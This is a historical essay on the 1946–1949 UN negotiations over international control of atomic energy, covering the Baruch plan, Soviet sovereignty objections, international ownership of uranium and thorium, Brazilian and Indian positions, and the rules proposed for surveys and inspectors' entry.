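# International ownership of uranium and surveys of Soviet territory: the sovereignty objections to atomic control, 1946–1949, and access demands in AI verification

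## Background: uranium, the bomb and the control talks of 1946

From 1946 to 1949 the United Nations tried to bring atomic energy under international control. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon. The authority would start with the world's uranium and thorium, and would survey the earth for deposits. The Soviet Union rejected this as a denial of its sovereignty and asked for a treaty banning the bomb. The two governments never agreed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

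### From ore to bomb

Atomic bombs and nuclear power stations both rely on fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus when a neutron strikes it. Each split releases more neutrons, and if enough of these split other nuclei, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. Early in 1946 five consultants to the US State Department based a plan for controlling atomic energy on this physics. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power agency), led them, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the science. The consultants wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction, so nobody could make atomic explosives or atomic power on a large scale without it.

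The consultants also considered fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, and judged it out of reach on earth for the foreseeable future. They were proved wrong in 1952, when the United States set off a hydrogen bomb. But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it, so the argument about uranium still held.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ in weight and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. About 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, which splits readily and can explode; nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. A bomb programme mines the ore, mills it into a concentrate and refines the concentrate into pure uranium compounds or metal. Two routes lead on from there:

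- An isotope separation plant raises the share of uranium-235 until the material will serve in a weapon. The product is enriched uranium, which the Hiroshima bomb used.
- A reactor exposes uranium-238 to neutrons and so turns some of it into plutonium, which a chemical plant then extracts. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

Thorium, slightly more abundant than uranium, cannot start a chain reaction. But with a fair amount of uranium to begin with, a reactor can turn thorium into another explosive, uranium-233. This was still secret in 1946, and the consultants did not name the product. They reasoned that perfect control of uranium would be enough, but that if some uranium escaped control, thorium would make the consequences much worse. They therefore wanted both metals controlled. Negotiators came to call the ores and their early products "source material", as distinct from the fuel that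 goes into a bomb or a reactor.

Generating electricity from uranium takes many of the same steps as making bombs, so an official standing in a mine or a refinery cannot tell which purpose the ore will serve. For this reason, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that a ban on weapons would fail if governments kept running their own plants and inspectors policed them. It cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, one type of separation plant, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. It proposed instead that the Authority run the dangerous steps itself. With national mining banned, any government caught mining uranium would have broken the agreement, and nobody would need to guess at its intentions.

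The scheme also depended on the geology of uranium and thorium. The consultants understood from experts that rich deposits occur only under special conditions, so the areas to survey would be "relatively limited". This was the weakest of their technical premises. Fred Searls, a mining engineer who joined the American delegation, already doubted that anyone could manage all the sources, and prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

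### The talks, 1945–1949

American officials knew their monopoly on the bomb would end but disagreed about when. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, two leading science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, expected a Soviet bomb in three to four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought twenty more likely. Bush and Conant were right. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly and called for a UN commission on atomic energy.

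Soviet ministers accepted the idea in Moscow that December, on condition that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada. The Assembly asked the commission for proposals on the exchange of basic science, on control to keep atomic energy peaceful, on the elimination of atomic weapons, and on "effective safeguards by way of inspection and other means". Soviet delegates would later cite the item on eliminating weapons, and the Americans the one on safeguards.

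The State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March. Dean Acheson's committee had commissioned the consultants who wrote it. In the same month President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to several presidents, to negotiate at the UN. Baruch presented the American proposal on 14 June, in the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority, spoke of "dominion" over uranium and thorium where the consultants had wanted ownership, and added punishments that no country could veto.

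Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Its parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop making and storing them, and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months, each would pass laws to punish violators. Gromyko left control to be settled later, and in July he refused the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

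When the political talks stalled, the Commission asked its scientists whether control was possible. They reported in the autumn that they saw no scientific reason to think it technically unfeasible. Their report expressly excluded political questions. The Soviet member called its conclusions hypothetical because the information, most of it American, was incomplete.

The Commission adopted its first report at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Little bargaining had taken place before the vote. According to the covering letter in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the Soviet delegate had taken no part in discussing the draft. The Polish delegate thought it useless to adopt any report before the permanent members of the Security Council agreed on principle.

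The Security Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission adopted a second report that September, again with ten votes in favour, but this time the Soviet Union voted against and only Poland abstained. The control scheme in these reports, which grew out of the American proposal, became known as the majority plan. By May 1948 the Commission had reached an impasse, and in its third report it asked to suspend its work. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in a non-binding vote of 40 to 6, with 4 abstentions. The Assembly also asked the Commission's six permanent members to resume consultations. A reference article from EBSCO dates their first meeting to 9 August 1949, twenty days before the secret Soviet test. Truman announced the test on 23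 September, and the talks stopped in November.

### The veto over punishment

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can punish a state only if none of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) objects. Baruch argued that this rule would let a great power block its own punishment. He wanted fixed penalties for offences ranging from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority's work, and said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main reason was that a government might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

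Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants had unanimously opposed writing sanctions into the plan. They saw its purpose as warning other governments, which would have perhaps a year's notice if a state seized a mine or plant and would then decide whether to fight. On this view the voting rule hardly mattered, because punishing a great power would mean war however the Security Council voted. The American delegation came close to the same position in July 1946, when it linked sanctions to Article 51 of the Charter, which lets states defend themselves without the Council's permission.

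American officials came to dislike the veto, but in the negotiations over the UN Charter they had insisted on one for themselves, because they would not let an untried organisation order American forces into war. The veto had a further use for the Soviet Union. Most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow, so the Soviet Union would usually be outvoted in any body that decided by majority.

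A second veto question bears more directly on access. In December 1946 the drafting committee could not agree on a Mexican amendment that would have barred any government from using a veto "or otherwise" acting to obstruct "the course of control or inspection". A state with that kind of veto could turn inspectors away at the border. The Soviet position on this question moved a little in 1947, when Soviet delegates proposed that the control body take its decisions by majority "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, thought the Americans should have asked which cases. He also thought that Baruch's stand on punishment had allowed Moscow to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", leaving the substance of control in the background. That is one participant's judgement, but if he was right, the quarrel over punishment, the loudest of 1946, is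 weak evidence of whether the two sides could have settled their other disputes.

### Stages: who gives up what first

The other dispute was over the order of events. Baruch offered that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over the technical knowledge once a control system was working effectively and penalties were in place, but he set no date. The Authority would take up its powers in stages, and the United States would give up its own activities as each stage required.

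American planners had a military reason for giving up the bomb in stages. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people, while the Soviet Union kept large forces. Bush warned that if the United States gave up the bomb in a single step, the Soviet Union would come out stronger. Acheson saw the early stages partly as a test of good faith that had to be passed before the plan went further. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm.

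Gromyko wanted the reverse order, a ban first and control afterwards. He argued again at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) that control exists to enforce a prohibition, so without one there is nothing to control. Soviet delegates also complained that they could not bargain fairly while the other side held the bomb. Their own order would have put the United States at a similar disadvantage, disarmed and relying on promises, since, as they conceded, nothing could guarantee a control agreement once the ban was signed.

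The order of the stages matters for the argument about access because control over raw materials came first. The consultants called it an essential prerequisite for all further progress, and Baruch made a full inventory of the world's uranium and thorium one of the Authority's earliest tasks. On the American timetable, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveys while the American bombs still existed. The Commission never settled when the bombs would be disposed of. In 1947 it could not agree on the word "destruction", because the American side cared most about what became of the nuclear fuel inside the weapons, and the Soviet side would not discuss the fuel separately from destroying the weapons.

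### Sovereignty

The two sides meant different things by "sovereignty". Soviet delegates meant a state's exclusive authority over its own territory and economy, so foreigners had no right to own its mines, direct its industry or move about the country. They also applied the principle to punishment. *Soviet's Proposal*, a press account of July 1946, reports Gromyko's argument that nations should punish violators within their own borders. The broadest version comes from a private conversation that autumn, in which the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev said his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* quotes this from an American note of the conversation.

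Baruch treated sovereignty as the power to make binding agreements, including ones that limit the state. He argued in October 1946 that every treaty takes something away from absolute sovereignty, and that states sign treaties freely because they gain by them. In his June speech he had been harsher, dismissing "narrow sovereignty" as a new name for isolation. The Commission's majority took up the milder version in 1948 and asked for a "voluntary sharing" of sovereignty in this one field. But a state may be free to admit inspectors by treaty and still lose the control over its territory that Soviet delegates meant by sovereignty. Wu adds that Baruch might have mentioned the right to withdraw, which is also part of sovereignty and would have softened the loss.

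### The claim about access

A familiar explanation for the plan's failure is its demand for access. The Soviet Union was a closed society that shut its territory, economy and officials off from foreign observation, and the plan required it to let foreigners search for uranium, run mines and plants, and look for hidden ones. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, wrote that entry to the country was never harder than between 1946 and 1954, and that the regime feared above all that outsiders would see how weak the war had left it. Some Americans foresaw the conflict. John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, suggested early in 1946 that the plan might be a way "to alter Russia's closed society"; Acheson replied in effect that atomic control could not accomplish that.

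The veto, the stages or the Soviet bomb programme might each have been enough to explain why the talks failed. If access was decisive, the plan's texts should contain demands that a closed state could not have met even in a milder form. Soviet objections in the UN debates should centre on entry and ownership, and should persist after the other side softened those points. The record of Soviet uranium should show that a survey would have exposed something worth hiding. Moscow should have signed later control agreements only after the demands for access shrank.

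Soviet documents bear on whether Stalin wanted an agreement at all. The introduction to one collection, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, as following the UN talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible, or even desirable. If they had already decided to build the bomb whatever the outcome of the talks, a less intrusive survey clause would have changed very little.

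## Ownership of uranium and thorium: what the plan's texts demanded

The demand for international ownership of uranium and thorium changed twice between March 1946 and September 1947. The consultants who wrote the American plan wanted the Authority to own or lease every useful deposit and do all the mining itself. Baruch asked for something vaguer. The UN Atomic Energy Commission then moved towards a scheme in which the international agency would own the ore but could license others to mine it. Brazil and India, which both supported international control, also objected to international ownership. Their objections help distinguish resistance that came from Soviet secrecy from resistance that any country with ore might have felt.

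### The clause from draft to draft

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* made control of the world's uranium and thorium the Authority's first purpose. Wherever the two metals occurred in useful quantities, the Authority had to "own them or control them under effective leasing arrangements". A government could therefore keep title to a deposit and lease it to the Authority, which would do the mining either way. The Authority would also own and run the refineries, own the stockpiles, supply the few industries that already used uranium, and sell by-products such as radium and vanadium. Once the plan was fully working, no nation would legally own raw materials, bomb fuel or the plants that made it.

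The Authority would still own the uranium and thorium after they left the mine. Governments that wanted fuel for research reactors or power stations would lease it. As owner, the Authority could set the conditions of use, and its staff would have a reason to enter the buildings where the fuel was. The consultants thought the Authority should lease only to governments, so that it would not deal directly with private firms.

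Baruch kept most of this in his June speech but loosened the part about ore. He said the Authority should bring uranium and thorium "under its dominion", with a pattern of control that would vary with the geology and economics of each deposit. He did not define "dominion", and the word left room for awkward cases, such as a gold mine with traces of uranium. He also asked for as little interference as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. He was much firmer about the output of reactors and separation plants, where the Authority "must own and control the product".

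American memoranda printed with the Commission's first report already dealt with compensation for the supplies and facilities that the Authority would acquire, and with the prices and quotas for the materials it would sell or lease. But the Commission's own chapter on declared mines and mills dealt with preventing diversion, the removal of material from a lawful operation for secret use. Judging by the headings in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949), the chapter relied on accounting, guards and inspection at the mine, and had the agency manage the separation plants.

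In the summer of 1947 the working groups preparing the second report returned to the question of ownership. *Atomic Energy Control* (1947), an article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, reported at the end of August that their papers would have the agency own all atomic ores and fuels "and, possibly, dangerous production plants". If that summary was accurate, the delegates were surer that the agency should own the ore than that it should own the plants, which reversed Baruch's emphasis.

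The agency probably became the owner of ore when it bought it from whoever had mined it, while the deposit in the ground stayed with the state or the landowner. The index lists control over deposits and mining under one heading and the purchase of source material under another, and an agency that already owned the ore underground would have had nothing to purchase. The compensation clause that Brazil obtained for the second report also supports this reading, since it promised payment for the "supply" of raw materials under agreements with the nations concerned. On this reading, a state gave up the right to keep or sell its uranium as it liked but did not hand over any of its territory.

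The second report also dealt with licences for mines, mills and dumps (heaps of rock or waste left by mining). Licences would have been pointless if the agency ran every mine, so nations or companies must have been expected to go on running some. The report had a separate heading for mines that yielded uranium only as a by-product. The Commission provided one set of rules for refineries that the agency ran and another, with guards, inspections and licences, for refineries in national or private hands.

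The agency's functions include production policy, and the chapter on mining refers to quotas throughout, but nobody had agreed on any figures. In July 1947 Brazil's delegate expected that fuel quotas and the siting of plants would, in practice, come up only after his country had left the Commission. The American delegation then agreed to discuss quotas before the end of the year.

These drafts are good evidence of what the majority demanded, but they cannot establish why Moscow refused. Gromyko rejected the American proposals in July 1946, when the American wording on ore was at its loosest and the Commission had not yet drafted an ownership clause. In 1947 the demand softened in one respect, since nations could now mine under licence, and the Soviet Union went from abstaining to voting against. That sequence is equally consistent with a Soviet government that considered ownership a side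 issue and one that would not accept any foreign ownership.

### The case for ownership over inspection

The consultants preferred international ownership because lawful national mining would be too hard to inspect. An inspector would have to follow the ore through the mill and refinery to its final use and notice if any went missing, even if the government was hiding the loss. If national mining were banned, he would only need to know whose mine it was. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called any mine not opened by the Authority a "red light" that needed no further evidence.

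The rule also made obstruction easier to recognise, because a government that interfered with a mine owned by the Authority would be seizing international property. The consultants could think of no clearer sign of danger. If the government owned the mine, it could blame an inspector's delay on an accident, a strike or a military secret.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report gave reasons beyond detection for international ownership of uranium. Rich ore lay in relatively few places compared with oil, and the report predicted that competition for it would produce intolerable tensions. If no nation could own uranium, nations would have no reason to compete for it. The report also questioned whether a pure police force could keep up with a young science. Inspectors who had never run a reactor would soon fail to recognise new ways of cheating, and good scientists would not stay in a job that consisted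 only of policing.

The consultants also presented ownership as a way to reduce inspection. They thought that thoroughly inspecting every part of a nation's industry would be an "unbearable burden". They planned no systematic or large-scale inspection except of raw materials, and argued that the sooner the Authority controlled the ore, the better the chance of avoiding the more burdensome kinds of inspection. A government that feared foreigners in its factories could thus keep most of its industry closed to inspectors in exchange for giving up its uranium mines and letting in geologists, whose rights of entry the next section covers.

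The exchange had a flaw because the Authority would also own other fuel and plants, and its staff would work in mines, refineries, reactors and laboratories across the country. The consultants counted this as an advantage, since staff running a plant would learn a good deal about the activities and trends around them, and inspection might take "a form scarcely recognizable as inspection". A government worried about espionage could read the same passage as a warning that the staff would be able to spy.

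The "red light" argument is also weaker than the consultants claimed. It depends on a ban on unauthorised mining, which a treaty can impose without giving the Authority ownership. If every mine needs an international licence, an unlicensed mine is just as illegal as a national mine would have been under the consultants' plan, and an inspector who finds one need not ask what the ore is for. Ownership makes a difference mainly at known mines, where the danger is that some of the output goes missing.

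### What a one per cent diversion is worth

A simple calculation shows how serious that danger is. Suppose a country's declared mines produce 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium and the government secretly diverts 1 per cent, or 10 tonnes. At 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the diverted metal contains

10,000 kg × 0.00711 ≈ 71 kg of uranium-235.

The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kg of enriched uranium, of which roughly 50 kg was uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-related body that has inspected nuclear plants since 1957, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 in enriched uranium as its planning figure for one bomb. So 71 kg looks like more than enough for one Hiroshima bomb, and nearly enough for three bombs by the agency's figure.

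A separation plant cannot extract all of the uranium-235, however. If its waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, a realistic figure, about 30 kg remains there. The plant would produce some 46 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, containing about 41 kg of uranium-235. That is less than the Hiroshima bomb contained but well above the later planning figure. On the same assumptions, producing enough for one bomb by the later figure takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, or 0.6 per cent of the output.

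An inspector would struggle to notice a loss of that size at the mine. Fairly rich ore has a uranium content of 0.5 per cent, so 1,000 tonnes of uranium would require 200,000 tonnes of ore, and the missing 1 per cent would be 2,000 tonnes of rock. The operator could drive that rock away unrecorded, or he could report the uranium content as 0.495 per cent and keep the difference at the mill. Ore varies from one truckload to the next, so an inspector who found such a gap would have trouble telling it from an honest sampling error.

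This supports the consultants' claim that lawful mining can hide diversion. It gives less support to ownership as the cure, because the Authority's own manager would have to weigh and sample the same rock with the same instruments. Ownership would still let the Authority design a mine and its accounts so that theft was easy to spot, leave alone the deposits that were hard to audit, and consider political conditions when choosing sites and staff. Most importantly, its manager would have no motive to falsify the figures. But the miners, drivers and guards would mostly be local people, and a police state could put pressure on them.

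The calculation also leaves out everything after the mine. Ten tonnes of natural uranium will not explode, so a government would also have to build a separation plant or a reactor in secret, and a graphite reactor of the 1940s needed some tens of tonnes merely to start. The consultants relied heavily on this point. They conceded that camouflage or a remote location could hide one illegal operation, but they thought the whole effort from mine to bomb so vast that it "should be impossible to hide". If they were right, a small leak at a mine matters much less than the figure of 71 kg suggests, and guards and accounts at the mine might be enough. If they were wrong about hidden plants, a leak of 1 per cent is already dangerous, and control over the ore is one of the few safeguards left.

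### What the consultants left open: compensation, quotas and balance

The consultants listed the difficult questions about ore without answering them: how the Authority would pay nations and private owners for the reserves it took over, which mines would run if the world needed less uranium than the known mines could produce, and how to keep stockpiles from growing large in one country and small in another. They believed practical answers existed but thought governments should work them out together, since a plan written by one country would have no validity.

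*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* went furthest on what it called strategic balance. It considered the possibility that the whole system might collapse, or that a government might seize the Authority's property. A UN guard could be little more than a token against the army of the country where a plant stood. The report therefore proposed spreading the stockpiles and plants among nations. If one nation seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs, and the seizure would give it no immediate advantage. The report called for the charter to include a plan for where everything would go, and for stocks of bomb fuel to be kept as small as sensible engineering allowed.

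The plan acknowledged that in 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, and that other nations had no security except American good intentions or a secret programme of their own. The Authority could give them security only by building similar plants inside their borders. To be as safe as the United States, the Soviet Union would therefore have to give up some privacy and accept on its own territory large plants and stockpiles that an international staff owned and ran.

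Strategic balance also conflicted with economic need. The large plants that made bomb fuel would produce power as a by-product, and the consultants wanted to allocate them among countries on strategic grounds. A host government could choose the site within its borders and take over the electricity or steam as it left the plant. The safer type of power station could go to the highest bidder, on the theory that countries without cheap coal or water power would offer more. But a poor country short of coal could still be outbid by a richer one with the same shortage.

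Baruch said governments could plan production and distribution fairly only after everyone knew all the current information on the world's uranium and thorium. So a government with ore would have to accept the Authority's dominion and admit its surveyors before anyone could tell it how much uranium it would be allowed to use.

### Brazil, India and other countries with ore

Brazil has left the clearest record of how this looked to a friendly country with ore. Its beaches contain monazite, a sand rich in thorium, and it sat on the Commission in 1947. On 27 August of that year its president, ministers and military chiefs met to decide what their delegate, the naval officer Álvaro Alberto, should say at the UN. The minutes of the Brazilian National Security Council (1947) show that he had been pressing four demands:

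- a compensatory price for the raw materials that a country supplied
- a larger share of nuclear fuel and electricity for the countries that supplied them
- priority for a processing plant and reactors in Brazil
- a permanent Brazilian seat on the agency's governing body

In July he thought the Americans had received only the last of these favourably. He had also put a reservation into the working papers, arguing that countries with raw materials should first contribute their quota to the rest of the world and then be free to use more of their own ore for peaceful purposes, under all the agency's safeguards.

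As a concession, the Americans then offered to have the second report promise "fair and equitable compensation" for raw materials under agreements with the nations concerned, where earlier drafts had offered only an appropriate price. Álvaro Alberto found this satisfactory and asked for permission to withdraw his reservation. The Foreign Ministry was ready to agree, but a government commission on strategic minerals wanted the treaty to state that compensation meant more than money and included the right to use Brazil's own thorium and uranium for energy.

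The minerals commission argued that international ownership was unfair. Water power was also unevenly distributed around the world, it said, and nobody proposed to take it away from the countries that had it. Nor would the owners of fuels, fertilisers or important metals let an international agency redistribute them. Brazil was short of coal and might need atomic power more than most countries. The commission wanted the ore to be first processed in Brazil. If that proved impossible, it wanted the agency to return the other metals in the ore. An officer at the meeting mentioned the value of one of these, tantalum, in jet engines. The American consultants had assigned the by-products to the Authority, which would sell them.

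Colonel Bernardino Corrêa de Matos Netto, who headed the minerals commission, told the ministers that Brazil could not oppose an international agency whose creation others had already accepted. He wanted Brazil's terms in the treaty because the country was not strong enough to win them afterwards. The Foreign Ministry's representative, Antonio Camilo de Oliveira, expected the agency to assign Brazil a quota "and nothing more". The finance minister summed up the common position as accepting control while keeping the right to process and use Brazilian ore. The Council voted unanimously to keep the demands.

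Two weeks later Brazil still voted for the second report, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947). The Commission had met some of Brazil's wishes. Besides the compensation clause, the report dealt with payment to mine owners for losses, and its rules for nationally held refineries left some room for domestic processing. When the Council met, the text still did not include the wider right for Brazil to use its own ore without a fixed limit.

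India, which has large thorium deposits in its southern beach sands, objected to international ownership of atomic raw materials. Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, speaking for India in the General Assembly in the autumn of 1948, proposed approving the majority plan "in substance" without endorsing every detail. She said India could not agree to international ownership of these materials while oil remained in private hands with no international control. She proposed full and free inspection, together with control of production, and argued that these would be adequate safeguards without ownership.

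General Andrew McNaughton of Canada and Hector McNeil of Britain defended ownership in the same debate. They accepted that it meant giving up some sovereign rights, but said that international cooperation always does. To the economic objection, they replied that countries such as Canada and the United States would be contributing the most, and still believed that international development would bring the fullest benefits. Canada mined uranium, so this was a real offer. But their reply did not answer Pandit's point about oil, and a country with an advanced atomic industry had less to fear from a quota than a country that had yet to build its industry.

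Belgium had more uranium at stake than Brazil or India because it ruled the Congo, whose ore had supplied much of the wartime American bomb programme. In 1944 it had secretly agreed to give the United States and Britain first claim on that ore. Belgium sat on the Commission in 1947 and was among the ten states that voted for the second report. International ownership would have replaced the 1944 agreement, so the Americans too were offering to give up an advantage in raw materials. South Africa, which had uranium in its gold ores, had no seat on the Commission, although the rules for by-product mines would have mattered more to it than to almost any other country.

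Brazil and India, both open societies, objected to international ownership because they wanted fuel, industry and a fair price. Brazil accepted the agency's safeguards even on the extra ore it hoped to use, though it wanted its own people to accompany the agency's prospectors. India offered full inspection in place of ownership. Since open countries also disliked ownership, Soviet hostility to it is by itself poor evidence that secrecy was the obstacle. Soviet delegates later raised an economic complaint close to Brazil's and suggested quotas as a substitute for ownership. Brazil voted for the plan even though its main demand was unmet, while the Soviet Union did not vote for it.

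### Mining under the American Atomic Energy Act

While Baruch was negotiating in New York, Congress was working on a bill to regulate uranium at home. Baruch gave the other delegations a booklet prepared for the Senate committee that had drafted the bill, and Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) set up a civilian commission and called for government control of the "production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", which meant bomb and reactor fuel such as enriched uranium and plutonium.

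Congress regulated ore less strictly. It defined source materials as ores containing uranium, thorium or beryllium (a light metal used in weapons), and other materials that the commission might add with the president's approval. Once source material had been mined, nobody could transfer possession or title to it without a licence. Private companies could therefore still own deposits, dig ore and hold title to it until they sold it. In the following years prospectors and private firms opened many new American mines, and the government bought what they produced.

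This was close to Baruch's division in June, with firm ownership of the fuel and looser control over the ore. By September 1947, however, the majority at the UN, with American support, wanted the international agency to own the ore as well. The United States was asking other governments to accept a stricter rule on mining than Congress had imposed on American companies. Had the plan passed, American ore would have come under the agency too, because the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the American programme to be consistent with international arrangements that the United States made.

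The difference is partly justified. A licensing law works inside a country because the government can search a mine, seize its records and prosecute its owner. A mining company that diverted ore would have had no separation plant to send it to. The consultants' plan had to deal with governments, which could build such a plant and order their own police to ignore violations. That is a good reason for stricter control of ore between states than within one, but it does not show whether the control had to include ownership. Pandit's alternative of inspection with limits on production was also designed for governments.

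## Surveys and entry: what the plan's texts demanded

An agency cannot own, license or ration ore that it does not know about, so the majority plan and Pandit's alternative both called for foreigners to search national territory for it. In 1946 American officials stated the right of entry in a few sentences. By September 1947 the UN Atomic Energy Commission had expanded it into fourteen pages of rules on flights, travel papers, warrants and compensation. The rules limited what the agency's staff could do, but do not seem to have permanently closed any kind of place to them.

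### What the Americans asked for in 1946

Earlier American proposals had concentrated on known sites. The Franck Report, written by atomic scientists in Chicago in June 1945, suggested posting resident agents to control how much ore was mined at each location and allotting each nation too little ore for large-scale isotope separation. That November, Vannevar Bush proposed starting with open laboratories and student exchanges. Inspectors would then enter nuclear laboratories and plants, and their work would widen until nobody dared to cheat. Ozga, who describes both schemes in *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (2001), also notes that the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, thought inspection impractical because it would take thousands of top scientists.

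A resident agent at a declared mine learns nothing about undeclared ones, so *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also called for the Authority to survey the world continuously for uranium and thorium. The Authority's geologists and mining engineers would need access to other countries to do this. The report described the expected burden as modest. It suggested that known geology might allow limits on access from the start, and expressed the hope that the need for access would shrink as surveyors ruled areas out. But the Authority would permanently keep the right to resurvey any region if it learned something new. Since the Authority was to know more about the subject than any government, in practice it would decide when new knowledge justified a return.

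Baruch asked for broader access in fewer words. In a passage on freedom of access he called for a guarantee of "adequate" entry and exit for everyone who was "qualified" to represent the Authority. That covered plant managers, accountants and inspectors as well as geologists, and he left "adequate" and "qualified" undefined. He called tight control of raw materials "a keystone of the plan" and gave prospecting two purposes, so the same geologists would look for ore for the Authority to develop and check that no government or citizen was mining in secret.

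Baruch also listed "willful interference with the activities of the Authority" among the offences that deserved fixed penalties. A government that turned back a survey party at a roadblock could therefore have committed an international crime, on the same list as seizing one of the Authority's plants. The physicist Leo Szilard had gone further in a 1945 memorandum addressed to President Roosevelt, which Ozga quotes, writing that any obstacle to the controls would have to be treated as equivalent to a declaration of war.

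### How a suspicion would become an inspection

The UN Atomic Energy Commission's first report, in December 1946, set out how the control agency would search for hidden activity. The delegates admitted that political considerations mattered more here than in most of their technical findings. They left the conflict between the agency's needs and national sovereignty to whoever later defined its powers. Their chapter therefore describes how much access detection would require, assuming that rules would stop the agency's staff from abusing their powers.

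They rejected routine inspection of a nation's whole industry as impracticable and undesirable. Beyond the mine and the mill, the agency would need reasonable grounds to suspect a particular plant or area, and could then inspect only as far as it took to settle the doubt. It would build up those grounds from several kinds of information:

- Governments would report periodically on rock formations that might hold uranium or thorium, on large mines, and on special equipment and supplies such as diffusion barriers, heavy water and very pure graphite. The delegates also thought it desirable to have reports on large engineering works and on the biggest producers and users of heat and electricity.
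- Aircraft would photograph the ground. In some cases the agency would hold a permanent right to fly periodically over areas that contained ore or probably did. Elsewhere it could fly when it showed grounds for suspicion.
- Ground parties would look for mines and large buildings, study the geology, sample materials for radioactive elements, and use seismic instruments to pick up blasting.
- The agency's staff at declared mines and plants would learn useful things in the course of their ordinary work.

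The delegates did not think any of these sufficient alone. An aerial photograph shows that somebody is mining but seldom what they are extracting, and a ground party cannot cover a mountain range without photographs to guide it. The agency would compare all the information it had and then decide which sites its officials needed to enter.

Entry required "demonstrable grounds for suspicion" and a legal procedure that must not delay legitimate access. The delegates made large exceptions for activities so close to atomic work that their existence alone justified an inspection. These included all mining in areas known or likely to contain significant uranium or thorium, and all plants that processed concentrates with even small proportions of either metal. Even without any suspicion of the owners, the agency would also visit all other mines, including tin and gold mines, at suitable intervals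 to check that nobody was recovering uranium or thorium as by-products, unless the geology ruled out the presence of either metal.

The delegates put so much weight on mines because later steps were harder to find. A uranium refinery can look like any chemical works. They judged a bomb workshop almost impossible to detect because it is small and has no distinguishing features. Reactors and separation plants are easier to find because they are large, use a great deal of power or cooling water, or need heavy shielding. The delegates saw no technical reason to expect smaller plants within the next few years. Splitting plants up to avoid notice would give a government more sites to hide.

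### Warrants, consent and military land

The first report left the "appropriate restraints" on the agency almost entirely undefined. In July 1947 the delegates had a seventeen-page working paper, the UN's *Rights of and limitations on the international agency* (1947). Seven weeks later the second report covered the subject on pages 57 to 70. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's 1949 index lists the rules by heading.

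One group of headings covers staff travel. Staff would carry a UN travel document called a laissez-passer, and the rules dealt with visas, travel facilities, and privileges and immunities. The same pages cite Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. The agency would notify national authorities of its surveys and work with liaison representatives, which was close to Brazil's wish to have its own people accompany the prospectors. Owners could claim compensation for damage caused by inspectors. In December 1946 the delegates had called for a right "to travel without restraint", so the attention to visas and notice was a concession to the host country. It also made obstruction possible, since an official who wanted to keep a geologist out could delay his visa application for a month.

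The rules divided flights into three types. Routine surveys covered areas known to contain source material. Spot surveys were presumably samples of other territory. Surveys on suspicion followed up evidence of hidden work. The rules on verifying governments' reports about ore also distinguished areas known to contain it from other areas. This was narrower than the first report, which had allowed periodic flights over ground that was merely likely to hold ore.

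Declared, licensed and reported activities had their own inspection rules. Where the agency suspected hidden work in "private or restricted places", the rules provided for a nation's "special consent", for warrants, and for the "courts, bodies or officials" who would issue them. These headings most likely mean that a government could open a restricted place by consenting, and that the agency could seek a warrant if the government did not consent. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court at The Hague, also appears in the rules on warrants.

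Much depended on which court issued the warrants. In an open society, warrants made inspection lawful, and they protected householders because judges were independent of the police. Soviet judges answered to the same party as the ministry that might be hiding a mine, so a national court could not have protected the agency against a refusal, and the Soviet government would have had a hidden veto. An international court could have protected the agency, but foreign judges would then have been ordering the Soviet government to admit inspectors on its own soil, which would have given it a new grievance.

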